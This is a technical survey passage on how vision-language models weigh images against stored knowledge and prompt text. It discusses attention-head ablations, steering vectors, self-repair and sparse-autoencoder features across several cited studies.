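Removing the "suppressing" heads had little effect, changing 0–0.9% of the visual answers and 0.5–19.2% of the memory-based ones. The 19.2% comes from Qwen2.5-VL 3B, where 14 of 73 examples changed from the remembered colour to the visible one. In the other four models, at most 6.2% of the memory-based answers changed.

By the working definition, the promoting heads are more interesting. Removing them makes the model answer the "usually" question with the picture's colour. This could happen whether the heads are suppressors or memory heads. To tell which they are, one could ask the "usually" question about both a blue and a red strawberry and check whether removing the heads moves the two gaps further apart. Lietzow and colleagues propose crossing the two questions with the two images as the next step but didn't run that experiment.

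### The same heads in stranger pictures

To test whether these heads handle only colour, Lietzow and colleagues repeated the analysis on pictures from WHOOPS!, a collection of images that violate common sense. One shows a snowplough clearing sand. The model should answer "snow" when asked what snowploughs generally clear, and "sand" when asked what this one is clearing.

A new search on WHOOPS! found most of the same promoting heads, from 20 of 24 in LLaVA-NeXT to all 12 in PaliGemma 10B. Removing the heads found on WHOOPS! changed 38–59% of the memory-based answers and 4–14% of the visual ones. The difference was statistically significant in every model except LLaVA-NeXT. Each model had only 17 to 33 usable pictures, but the overlap is good evidence that the heads aren't specific to colour. They could still be specific to the wording of the question, since this test also compared a question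 about the picture with a question about things in general.

In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem by giving the model a neutral sentence to complete. In one example, the picture shows a wolf howling at the sun, and the text is "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With the picture, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" rose to 26%. Across 436 such examples, LLaVA-NeXT still preferred the commonsense word 27% of the time.

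Ortu and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of every component at the last token. Attention layers tended to favour the word that matched the picture, and MLP layers the commonsense word. Individual heads that strongly favoured either word were rare and mostly in late layers. The researchers picked the 20 heads that most often favoured the picture's word and the 20 that most often favoured the commonsense word. In LLaVA-NeXT, the first group gave about 60% of its attention to the image and the second gave 28%, compared with an average of 22% across all heads.

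A head counts as favouring common sense if its output gives "moon" a higher score than "sun". A competitor would do this by raising the score for "moon" and a suppressor by lowering the score for "sun", so this group may contain both. The attention figures don't rule out suppressors, because these heads attend to the image, as a head must if it lowers "sun" in response to the picture.

### Strengthening and weakening both groups

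Ortu and colleagues tested the 40 heads by scaling the heads' attention at the last token. They multiplied the picture-favouring heads' attention to visual tokens by 1 − λ and the memory-favouring heads' attention to text by 1 + λ, with λ between −3 and 3. A positive λ should favour memory, and a negative λ should favour the picture. In LLaVA-NeXT, the share of commonsense completions rose from 27% to as much as 74% in one direction and fell to 16% in the other. In Gemma 3 12B, the share reached 83%. Scaling attention in 100 random heads in the same way had no substantial effect.

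The chosen heads can influence the outcome, but the formula can reverse a head's visual contribution as well as strengthen or weaken it. At λ = 1, the picture-favouring heads take nothing from the image. At λ = 3, the factor is −2, so they subtract twice as much visual content as they would normally add. Part of the shift towards memory may therefore come from an artificial signal against the picture that the intact model doesn't produce. Changing both groups of heads at once also makes it impossible to tell how much each contributed.

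Ortu and colleagues argue that the picture-favouring heads work specifically on conflicts rather than as general visual heads, because blocking these heads from attending to the image did not change accuracy on POPE, which asks whether an object is present. Accuracy stayed at 84% in Gemma 3 and 87% in LLaVA-NeXT, but dropped to 50% without any image. Alternatively, many heads may carry the information that POPE requires, so the model can do without these 20. This would fit Kadir and Sonntag's finding that a model could still mostly recognise what a photograph showed after they blocked even the most necessary set of 100 heads. The POPE test also used λ = 1 on one group of heads, a milder change than the strongest ones in the conflict experiment.

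The replication on recoloured objects is more convincing. With the text "The color of the strawberry is", 13 of the 20 image-favouring heads in LLaVA-NeXT and 14 of the 20 in Gemma 3 were the same as before, as were 10 of the 20 memory-favouring heads in each model. Turning the heads towards memory again made the models name the object's usual colour more often. Turning them towards the image made little difference, since the models already named the visible colour most of the time.

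Ortu and colleagues also deleted the visual tokens that the picture-favouring heads attended to most. Deleting the top 10–30% markedly raised the share of commonsense completions, which eventually levelled off around 80%. Deleting the same number of random tokens changed little. These heads therefore attend to the part of the picture that contradicts common sense, and the model returns to the remembered answer once that part is gone. The model seems to retrieve "moon" from memory throughout and to answer "sun" when the signal from the picture is stronger, as expected if the two simply compete.

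### Steering vectors from two questions

Golovanevsky and colleagues changed the outcome without choosing any heads. For each of their three models, they averaged the difference between the last token's activations under the "this" and "most" questions about the same recoloured pictures:

$$S = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(h_i^{\text{this}} - h_i^{\text{most}}\right)$$

D is the number of pictures and h<sub>i</sub> is the activation for picture i at a given layer. Adding S to the last token while the model runs steers it towards the image, and subtracting S steers it towards memory. The vectors worked best over a span of 4 to 12 consecutive layers in the middle to late part of the model. These are the shares of answers that changed as intended:

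| Model | Colour, towards image | Colour, towards memory | Size, towards image | Size, towards memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 89.9% | 57.2% | 66.9% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 93.6% | 56.8% | 85.5% | 52.4% |
| Janus-Pro | 94.0% | 46.3% | 71.4% | 45.2% |

Steering towards the image was easier than steering towards memory in every case. Lietzow and colleagues see this as support for their view that answering from memory depends on a special set of heads and answering from the image does not. But Golovanevsky and colleagues tested each vector on inputs that the model had originally got wrong, so the two directions started from different sets of examples. The model may have been close to answering correctly on the pictures where it wrongly answered from memory, in which case a small push would be enough to change its answer.

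The vectors also changed the models' attention to visual tokens. On the colour task, steering LLaVA-NeXT towards the image increased this attention by up to 40%, compared with 13% from changing "most" to "this" in the question. Steering towards memory reduced it by up to 16%. In Qwen2-VL, the corresponding changes from steering were +22% and −25%.

A question about strawberries in general thus makes these models attend less to the picture, and steering can strengthen that effect. A component that diverts attention from the picture could be a suppressor, but the steering vector doesn't identify one because it combines all the differences between the two questions in the outputs of earlier heads and MLP layers.

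## Attention heads that favour the text of the prompt over the image

The prompt's text can also contradict the image. If a user asks a model to describe the four cats in a photograph of three, the wrong number comes from the text rather than the model's memory, so researchers know where the competing answer enters the model.

### Prompts that overstate a count

Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, created conflicts between prompt and image using CountBench, a set of 491 pictures of countable objects. They first asked LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, each with about 7 billion parameters, how many objects each picture showed. For each model, they kept the pictures it counted correctly, then told it to describe one to five more objects than the picture showed, with prompts such as "Describe the 4 cats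 in the image."

The models usually gave the true number when the picture contained two to four objects. About 20–40% of replies repeated the false number in the prompt, mostly when it was off by one. With more objects, that share approached 80–90%, and the models would, for example, describe fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine. When the researchers asked only for the count, the models gave the correct number a high probability for up to four objects and a lower one for five or more. The models therefore followed the prompt mostly where the visual evidence was weak, as one would expect if the prompt and image simply competed.

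To find the heads responsible, Rudman and colleagues replaced a head's output at every position t with its average over all T positions:

$$\tilde{H}_t = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T} H_s$$

The head then adds the same vector everywhere and no longer passes on anything specific to one word or patch. They did this for one head at a time and ranked the heads by how often the reply changed from the false count to the true one. The best single head achieved this in 49% of cases in LLaVA-OneVision, 39% in Qwen2-VL and 31% in Janus-Pro. Removing several of the top heads together worked better, and the researchers settled on three heads for Qwen2-VL and ten for each of the others. (In Qwen2-VL, removing ten corrected only 3% of the replies, probably because it damaged the model.)

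| Model | False count: intact | Random heads removed | Copying heads removed | True count: intact | Random heads removed | Copying heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.6% | 37.8% | 1.4% | 45.7% | 48.5% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 56.5% | 54.6% | 3.2% | 37.7% | 39.0% | 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1% | 58.3% | 10.2% | 30.5% | 34.0% | 70.9% |

Copying nearly disappeared, but not all of the copied answers became correct. The share of replies that gave neither number rose from 5–12% to 19–26%, and some of these replies contained no number at all.

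The same heads also affected how the models described colour, although colour was not used to select them. Given a prompt like "Describe the purple banana" and an image of a yellow banana, LLaVA-OneVision named the true colour 1% of the time with the heads intact and 79% of the time with them removed. Removing the heads raised the rate from 20% to 70% in Qwen2-VL and from 15% to 45% in Janus-Pro.

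### What the copying heads do

Seven of the top ten heads in LLaVA-OneVision and five of the top ten in Qwen2-VL are in the first layer. The two models have different vision encoders but the same language model, Qwen2, and they share five of their top ten heads, including the top two. Rudman and colleagues conclude that the copying mostly comes from the language model.

The first layer is a strange place for a choice between image and text, because its heads act on the input before any other layer has processed it. Removing them might just garble the number in the prompt, leaving the equivalent of "Describe the cats". Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, gives another reason for caution. In a word-copying task for GPT-2, four of the five most important heads were in the first two layers. They clearly mattered more than random heads, but a larger run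 found no good evidence that they mattered more for copying than for arithmetic. General damage can't explain the counting result, though, since it wouldn't make true counts so much more common.

The name "copying heads" is also imprecise, because the models could still copy without them. After removing the heads, the researchers asked the models to repeat a sentence if the picture contained a certain object, and the models did so correctly in 96–100% of cases.

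Removing the heads changed the form of the replies differently in each model. Numbers appeared as digits in the prompts, and 44% of Janus-Pro's replies also used digits, nearly all with the false number. Without the heads, only 3% used digits. LLaVA-OneVision rarely used digits even with the heads intact. In the colour task, Qwen2-VL was the only model that followed the prompt's phrasing more often without the heads (54% of replies, up from 40%), but it repeated the false colour less often, writing "the yellow banana" instead of "the purple banana", for example.

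### Captions that contradict the image

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, paired images with false captions, such as a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat". They asked four 7-billion-parameter models either what the image showed or what the caption said, and offered five options that included both answers.

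InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision often answered from the image even when the question was about the caption. Qwen2.5-VL mostly answered from the right source on Pascal VOC, a set of ordinary photographs, but usually gave the caption's answer when asked about images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Those images are only 32 × 32 pixels, so the visual evidence may again have been weaker. Probes on the Pascal VOC examples recovered the image's label and the caption's label with high accuracy, as well as whether the two matched.

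Hua and colleagues then multiplied the output of one head at a time in Qwen2.5-VL by factors from −10 to 10, at the last token of the prompt. They used 100 conflicting pairs from Pascal VOC and looked for heads whose effect grew steadily with the factor. Some heads favoured the image and others the caption, whatever the question. A third type, which they call router heads, favoured whichever source the question asked about. These are the accuracies after multiplying one head of each type by 10:

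| Amplified head | VOC, image question | VOC, caption question | CIFAR-10, image question | CIFAR-10, caption question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 86.0% | 34.5% | 98.3% |
| Router head | 95.2% | 92.3% | 44.5% | 98.1% |
| Image head | 96.3% | 55.0% | 47.5% | 90.5% |
| Caption head | 73.5% | 96.3% | 24.8% | 99.3% |

The heads had similar effects on most of the other datasets. But a tenfold increase is far outside a head's normal range, so it shows how the head can affect the answer, not how much it contributes in the intact model. None of the three heads is among the 29 that Lietzow and colleagues linked to conflicts with stored knowledge in the same model, although the two studies selected heads in quite different ways.

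A third study looked at questions that presuppose an object the picture doesn't contain. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, copied head activations from a run with a neutral question into a run with the misleading one. They found "driving" heads that favour the false premise and "resisting" heads that oppose it in five models. The driving heads had about 1.5 times the total influence of the resisting heads, spread over more heads. Removing driving heads lowered the rate of answers that followed the premise from 44% to 22% in LLaVA-NeXT, but only from 29% to 23% in Qwen2.5-VL. Removing resisting heads raised the rate, and removing random heads hardly changed it.

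### A failure that no single head explains

In *Anchored, Not Graded*, Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the slant of dotted surfaces in degrees, with the distortion of the dots as the only cue. The answers clustered at a few anchor values, mainly 0° and ±45°, whatever the slant. Yet a linear probe on Qwen2.5-VL-3B's visual tokens explained 83% of the variation in slant.

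Following Rudman and colleagues, they removed attention heads one at a time, replacing each of the 576 heads in Qwen2.5-VL-3B with its average output, and tested the model on 400 pictures. No removal made the answers vary smoothly with the slant. A few made the main anchor somewhat less common, but most moved answers from one anchor to another. Removing each of the 784 heads in Qwen2-VL-7B gave a similar result, although this is the model in which removing one head had corrected 39% of the copied counts. One removal created a new anchor at −23°, a value from an example in the prompt, so removing a head can also cause copying.

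One possible explanation is that the models never learned to turn dot patterns into degrees, a skill they could gain from training but not from the removal of a head. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on labelled pictures, adjusting only query and value matrices in its attention layers, the average error fell from 48° to 5° and the number of different answers rose from 3 to 171. A missing skill would explain the anchoring without a suppressor, but the ablations can't rule out a suppressor because they removed only one head at a time.

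### What single-head ablation misses

Suppose head A adds 4 to the score of the prompt's answer, and the image adds 2 to the score of the image's answer. If head A stops working, a previously inactive backup head B adds 3 to the score of the prompt's answer.

| Heads removed | Prompt's answer | Image's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 |
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| A and B | 0 | 2 |

Removing either one alone doesn't change the answer, so a search that tests heads one at a time would find neither. The same could happen with two heads that suppress the image.

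Backup of this kind is well documented in text models. McGrath and colleagues found that removing one attention layer causes another to compensate, and named this *The Hydra Effect* (2023). Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single heads:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Δlogit is the change in the correct word's score after the removal, and ΔDE is the change in what the head itself adds to that score. If a head adds 0.5 and its removal lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. Perhaps 30% of it came from the model's final rescaling step rather than from other heads. Removing a head tends to shorten the final vector, and the rescaling then magnifies what remains.

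An effect can also be spread over many heads without any backup. If ten heads each add 0.5, removing one lowers the score by 0.5 but leaves the answer unchanged. Removing one of the memory heads identified by Lietzow and colleagues cut the remembered colour's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points, even when the answer didn't change. In the slant experiment, recording the scores of different angles could have revealed such partial effects, which can't be seen in a list of final answers.

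Testing whether heads truly back each other up requires removing them together. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, compared the effect of removing pairs of heads with the sum of their separate effects, and identified three heads that can stand in for one another. An exhaustive search takes a lot of compute, since 576 heads form more than 165,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues leave the study of groups of heads to future work.

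Backup between heads doesn't seem to dominate in the counting task. If it did, removing heads together should correct more answers than the sum of the separate removals. In Qwen2-VL, removing the top three heads separately corrected 39%, 27% and 17% of answers, a total of 83%, but removing them together corrected only 67%. Evidently, removing any one of several heads was enough for many pictures. This comparison can't detect heads that back each other up so well that neither made the ranking.

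### Suppression or a louder answer

Most of the evidence suggests that the copying heads strengthen the prompt's answer rather than suppress visual information. The top copying head in LLaVA-OneVision hardly attends to the visual tokens. In Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, removing the heads changed accuracy on the plain counting question by less than one percentage point, whereas removing a general suppressor of visual information should have improved it. Rudman and colleagues also tested prompts that gave the *correct* number. Without the heads, the probability of the correct number word fell by 33% in Qwen2-VL and 18% in LLaVA-OneVision, and the correct digit became less likely in Janus-Pro. These drops are consistent with the heads supporting whatever number the prompt contains, though the probability of the correct digit rose by 14% in Qwen2-VL.

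LLaVA-OneVision is the most likely exception. Its accuracy on the plain question rose from 76.9% to 81.2% when the copying heads were removed, compared with 77.3% when random heads were removed. That question contains no false number to copy, so the copying heads may also interfere with the use of the image. But the gain amounts to about 21 pictures, and the researchers had chosen the heads for producing correct counts on the same benchmark. Removing the heads also increased the models' attention to visual tokens, most of all in LLaVA-OneVision, but attention share is a poor measure of how much a model uses those tokens.

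None of these experiments measures the image's contribution separately. Rudman et al. and Hua et al. counted answers, and Jiang et al. used the difference between the log-probabilities of the false and true answers. Like the restoration score, these measures can't distinguish a strengthened text answer from a suppressed visual one.

A better test would compare two numbers that are both absent from the prompt. The prompt would always mention four cats, while one picture shows three and an otherwise similar one shows two. U, the image's influence in the working definition, is then the score of "three" minus the score of "two" with the three-cat picture, less the same difference with the two-cat picture. If the image adds 3 to the score of the number it shows, U is 3 − (−3) = 6. A head that only adds to the score of "four" doesn't change U. If a suppressing head cuts the image's contribution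 from 3 to 1, U is 2, and removing the head raises it to 6. The random heads used for comparison should have outputs of similar size, because removing almost any head could raise U a little through the rescaling effect that Rushing and Nanda describe.

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) split a single head's output into a part from the visual tokens and a part from the text. The split is exact because the output is a weighted sum over positions. They then estimate how the answer's score would change if either part were zero. Their scores are the log-probability of the current word or the difference between "yes" and "no", both of which also depend on competing words. Using the raw score of the answer the image supports, such as "three", would avoid this. If that score rose when a head's visual part was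 set to zero, the head would be lowering it. The method would still miss suppression that acts on visual information already copied to text positions, because it counts everything from those positions as text.

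## What sparse autoencoders find inside vision-language models

An attention head can carry several signals at once, so removing a head that lowers the score of "blue" may also remove information the model needs. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer a smaller unit by splitting activations into features from a learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature represents one recognisable thing, such as the colour blue or the shape of a banana. Most SAE work on vision-language models describes what activations contain and does not look for suppression, but it indicates where a suppressing feature could appear and how far to trust the name given to a feature.

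### The encoder, the decoder and the training loss

An SAE takes an activation vector h from one layer of a frozen model. The simplest version tested by Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns h into a longer vector z with one entry per feature, and ReLU replaces negative entries with zero. The decoder then rebuilds h from the features that remain. If v<sub>i</sub> is column i of W<sub>dec</sub>, the reconstruction ĥ is a constant plus the sum of all z<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub>. So v<sub>i</sub> is the direction of feature i, and z<sub>i</sub> is its activation. Training minimises

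$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, so a larger λ leaves fewer of them active. A TopK SAE controls the number of active features directly by keeping the k largest entries of z and setting the rest to zero.

An SAE's width is the number of features in its dictionary. *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an SAE for layer 21 of Qwen3-VL-8B that turns vectors of 4,096 numbers into 32,768 features, of which 32 are active at a time. Allowing more active features improves the reconstruction but tends to make each feature harder to interpret. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025), an SAE explained 31.3% of the variance in an image encoder's activations with one active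 feature and 74.9% with 50.

### Where a suppressing feature could appear

Researchers can train an SAE at any point between the image and the answer, and a suppressing feature would look different at each point.

If an image shows a blue banana, a banana-shape feature in the vision encoder might weaken the encoding of "blue" in later encoder layers. Removing that feature would increase the image's influence on the answer, so it would meet the working definition of a suppressor. But most encoders never receive the question. Their features are the same whether the user asks about that banana or bananas in general, and whether the language model answers "blue" or "yellow", so they can't reveal a decision the language model makes later.

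The projected visual tokens have the same limitation. An SAE trained on them could show that a "blue" feature is strong before the projector and weak after it, which would be encoding loss.

Inside the language model, the states at the image positions pass through many more layers, but they don't depend on the question if the image comes before it and the model uses causal masking. A suppressing feature might change a patch's keys so that queries from the text no longer match them. Its direction could be unrelated to "blue", so a researcher searching colour features would miss it.

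The question, the image and the model's memory all come together at the answer position. A feature that directly suppresses "blue" would be active there for the blue banana and inactive for the grey one, and its contribution to the score of "blue",

$$z_i \, (u_{\text{blue}} \cdot v_i),$$

would be negative (leaving aside the final rescaling and the effects of later layers). A competing memory feature would be active for both bananas and raise "yellow". Comparing the two photographs could therefore separate likely suppressors from likely competitors, before an experiment that removes them.

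*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar et al., 2026) trained SAEs on text positions in three models to find features that support spatial reasoning, reading text in images and responses to unsafe requests. It didn't compare matched images in this way.

SAEs can miss spatial relationships between objects, as a study of construction safety suggests. In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, Zhou (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 355 pairs of pictures with a worker either near an excavator or safely away from it. The model judged 74% of the safe pictures to be hazardous. Zhou trained SAEs on the vision encoder, the projector and three layers of the language model, and they explained 79.5–83.9% of the variance. One feature at the projector tracked the worker with an AUROC of 0.857, and one in the encoder tracked the excavator with 0.826.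 The best single feature for whether the worker was near the machine, in layer 21 of the language model, reached only 0.548, barely above chance, while a linear probe on the same layer reached 0.824.

Zhou concludes that the spatial relation is spread over many features. The relation might also be encoded in the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so finding no feature for something is weak evidence that the model doesn't encode it.

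The model's scores suggest competition in this case. Adding a worker far from the excavator raised the score for "hazard" relative to "safe" by 1.48, and moving the worker close raised it by another 0.62. So the model uses the distance, but the presence of both a worker and an excavator raises the score more.

### Features with a single meaning in image encoders

Pach and colleagues tested whether SAE features are easier to interpret than the neurons of CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions. They trained SAEs on ImageNet photographs and scored each feature by how similar its activating images are. The score averages the similarity of all pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images strongly activate the feature. They measured similarity with a separate vision model, DINOv2.

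The best original neuron scored 0.01 in every layer tested. The best feature of an SAE with the same width scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and SAE type, and the best features of the widest SAEs reached 1.00. About 90% of the features in a same-width SAE scored higher than the original neurons.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards SAEs. Pach and colleagues rescaled all activations to run from 0 to 1, so almost every image gets some weight for an ordinary neuron, while most images get none for an SAE feature because its activation on them is exactly zero. A feature that responds to only a few near-identical photographs could also get a very high score without representing a useful concept.

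A user study provides a better check of the score. Seventy-one people answered 1,000 questions, each showing two sets of 16 images. Each set strongly activated a different feature or neuron. People chose the set whose images looked more similar and more focused on one thing. Each question got three answers, and the majority counted. The majority choice agreed with the score 79.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement rose from 55.7% for pairs with nearly equal scores to 93.5% for pairs with very different ones.

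The study supports the score as a measure of how alike a feature's strongest images look to people. It doesn't test whether weaker activations have the same meaning, or what the feature does in the model. Most of the SAEs in these experiments also came from CLIP's summary token for the whole image, which models like LLaVA usually leave out when they pass visual tokens to the language model. (For their steering experiments, Pach and colleagues trained a separate SAE on other tokens, and changing one of its features did change LLaVA's descriptions.)

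### Shared features for images and text

*Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on a mixture of image and text positions at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 of the language model inside LLaVA-NeXT 7B. The SAEs had about 32,000 features per layer, with an average of only five active at a time.

To test whether images and words share features, human raters separately described the images and the text that activated each feature. A feature counted as multimodal if the two descriptions matched. The share of multimodal features rose with depth. The raters saw only 25 SAE features per layer, so a share near 50% would have a standard error of 10 percentage points. But individual neurons showed the same trend, so it is less likely to be an artifact of the SAEs.

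Steering experiments also suggest that the model represents images and words with different directions in the layers where it takes information from the image. Rajaram and colleagues built directions for ImageNet classes from the model's activations on photographs. Adding these directions at the image positions could make the model describe an object that wasn't there, but directions built from the corresponding words worked no better than random ones.

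The image-based directions had less effect in deeper layers. Rajaram and colleagues think the model stops using the image positions about halfway through, because setting those positions to zero after layer 12 hardly affected the coherence of its replies. But coherence here means roughly that the text is well formed, and a well-formed reply can still describe the wrong picture. Ghosh and colleagues compared captions with those of the intact model and found that visual tokens had to remain available into the late layers. The weaker effect of steering in deeper layers is better evidence that image positions matter less there, though it doesn't show that they stop mattering.

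### The dispute over late alignment

If visual tokens ended up in the same format as words, researchers could interpret them with an SAE trained on text alone. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, tested this by connecting a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen language model, Gemma-2-2B-it, and training only a linear projector between them. Because the language model never changed, existing SAEs from the Gemma Scope collection still fitted it. For each layer l they measured the average reconstruction error at the N image positions:

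$$E_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert h_{l,i} - \text{SAE}_l(h_{l,i}) \rVert_2^2$$

They also measured the fraction of features that were active. Then, after excluding features that fire on a large share of inputs, they took the three most active features for each of 1,000 images and asked GPT-4o whether any of those features' text descriptions matched something in the image.

All three measurements converged around layer 18 of 26. In earlier layers, the visual tokens had high reconstruction errors, activated many features at once and rarely matched the descriptions. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the vision encoder's output is poorly suited to the language model's early layers.

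*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeats these measurements with three language models and three vision encoders (CLIP, DINOv2 and I-JEPA). It finds late alignment in both Gemma models but not in LLaMA. It also tries a training method called VISTA, which adds the SAE's reconstruction error at chosen layers to the projector's training loss.

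| Study | Language model | Training | Where visual tokens fit the text dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B-it | Standard | From about layer 18 of 26 |
| Kravets and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it | Standard | Only in late layers |
| Kravets and colleagues | LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | Standard | In no layer |
| Kravets and colleagues | All three | VISTA | From the first layer |

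With DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B-it, VISTA roughly tripled how often feature descriptions matched the picture. It slightly lowered benchmark performance in the smallest model and mostly raised it in LLaMA. Late alignment is therefore not universal, and a vision-language model can work without it.

It is less clear why LLaMA differs. Each SAE fits only one language model, so changing the model also changed the SAE, which may explain some of the difference. The reconstruction error also isn't divided by the length of the vector, so long visual vectors could produce large errors even if the SAE captured the same proportion of them as it does for text. The matching of descriptions doesn't have this problem, and it also stayed low throughout LLaMA.

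Batra and colleagues found more evidence of a mismatch in early layers, using models whose developers had trained the language model on images too. They started from text dictionaries and trained them further on text positions, image positions or both. Training on text positions gave the lowest reconstruction error and kept the features closest to their original directions. Including image positions rotated the features much more, especially in early layers. (Venhoff is also an author of this study.)

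Visual information may still be present when a text dictionary fits it poorly. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, trained separate SAEs on image and text embeddings from four CLIP-type encoders. Features for the same concept often pointed in different directions. For example, the image and text features for baseball tended to be active together, with a correlation of 0.67, but their directions were 0.42 apart in cosine distance, where 0 means identical. A single SAE can reconstruct both kinds of input best by giving such a concept two features. A dictionary trained only on text would lack the image feature. This would fit the result from Krojer and colleagues, who used a different method and found interpretable visual tokens at every layer.

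Late alignment is also poor evidence of suppression, because visual tokens in these models align at the same layer whether or not the model later uses them.

Kravets and colleagues checked whether the visual token that most strongly activated a feature lay inside the object that the feature described. With Gemma-2-2B-it, the token was inside the object 92.7% of the time for DINOv2, 70.2% for I-JEPA and only 20.1% for CLIP. This complicates experiments on particular objects in CLIP-based models, because removing a "banana" feature only from the patches that show the banana could leave much of the feature in place in other patches.

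### Dense features and fragmented concepts

SAEs are easiest to interpret when few features are active, but images often need many. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh et al., 2025) found about 500 or more active features per patch in CLIP-B/32, compared with 12–74 per token in the language model GPT-2 Small, at a similar level of explained variance. With around 50 patches, one image produces some 25,000 feature activations. When *Prisma* allowed only 64 or 128 active features, some features still responded to unrelated things.

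They suggest several reasons. Images may contain denser information than text, and a patch is a larger part of an image than a word is of a long passage. The summary token and the patches may need different numbers of features, and the training methods come from work on language. The number of active features also depends on how heavily training penalises them, as the average of five in LLaVA-NeXT illustrates.

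A sparse autoencoder can also split one visual concept across several features. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) attributes this to the training loss, which treats neighbouring patches as unrelated. A signal that suppresses visual tokens could be split in the same way, so removing one feature might have no visible effect.

### Features that change with the random seed

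Retraining an SAE from a different random starting point often produces different features. According to *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), Paulo and Belrose found that only about 30% of features matched between runs in large SAEs, whereas 93.3% matched in a dictionary of 15 features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also reports that matches fell from 91.8% at a width of 512 to 54.5% at 32,768.

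*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that frequent features with clear meanings tend to be stable and rare ones less so. Suppressors may therefore be among the less stable features, because a feature that matters only when an image contradicts the model's memory would probably be rare. Groups of features may be more dependable, since *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that the spaces they span recur even when the individual features don't. Archetypal SAEs, which are designed to be more stable, seemed to solve the problem for vision models, but *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes much of their advantage to starting every run from the same dictionary.

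Two features can point in the same direction and still be active on different patches. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what matched features do. He removed a feature from a vision encoder, recorded the change δ in the encoder's output, and did the same with the matching feature from another run, which gave a change δ′. The pair passed if

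$$\frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2} \leq 0.25$$

| Encoder and layer | Width | Active features per token | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% |

At layer 11 of DINOv2, doubling the SAE width to 6,144 lowered the share to 41%. Almost no pairs passed in the control experiments, so the matches are not due to chance. But a researcher who finds a suppressing feature in one SAE has good reason to look for it in a second SAE trained from another seed. Li tested only vision encoders, and the rates inside a language model could differ.

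### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE can explain a high share of the variance and still lose information that matters. Suppose an activation has a squared length of 100, and the part that encodes "blue" contributes 1. An SAE that loses only this part still captures 99% of the squared length, but its dictionary will have no "blue" feature.

Rajaram and colleagues tested how well LLaVA-NeXT performs on three question-answering benchmarks when SAE reconstructions replace its activations. Replacing activations at the image positions lowered accuracy only slightly. Replacing them at every position lowered it nearly to chance, and the model no longer gave coherent answers. They think this happened because they trained the SAEs mostly on captions, which look quite different from multiple-choice questions. These SAEs preserve much less of what the model needs when the text positions are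 also replaced. One of those is the answer position, where a suppressor of the visual answer would be easiest to recognise.

Joseph and colleagues found that inserting the reconstruction can also improve a model. In some layers of CLIP and DINO, it lowered the loss, perhaps because the SAE filtered out noise. If a researcher passes an activation through an SAE, deletes one feature and sees the model use the image more, the reconstruction may therefore have caused the improvement, rather than the deletion. Li's method avoids this problem by subtracting only the feature's contribution, z<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub>, from the original activation, which preserves whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

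## Switching sparse autoencoder features on and off to change reliance on the image

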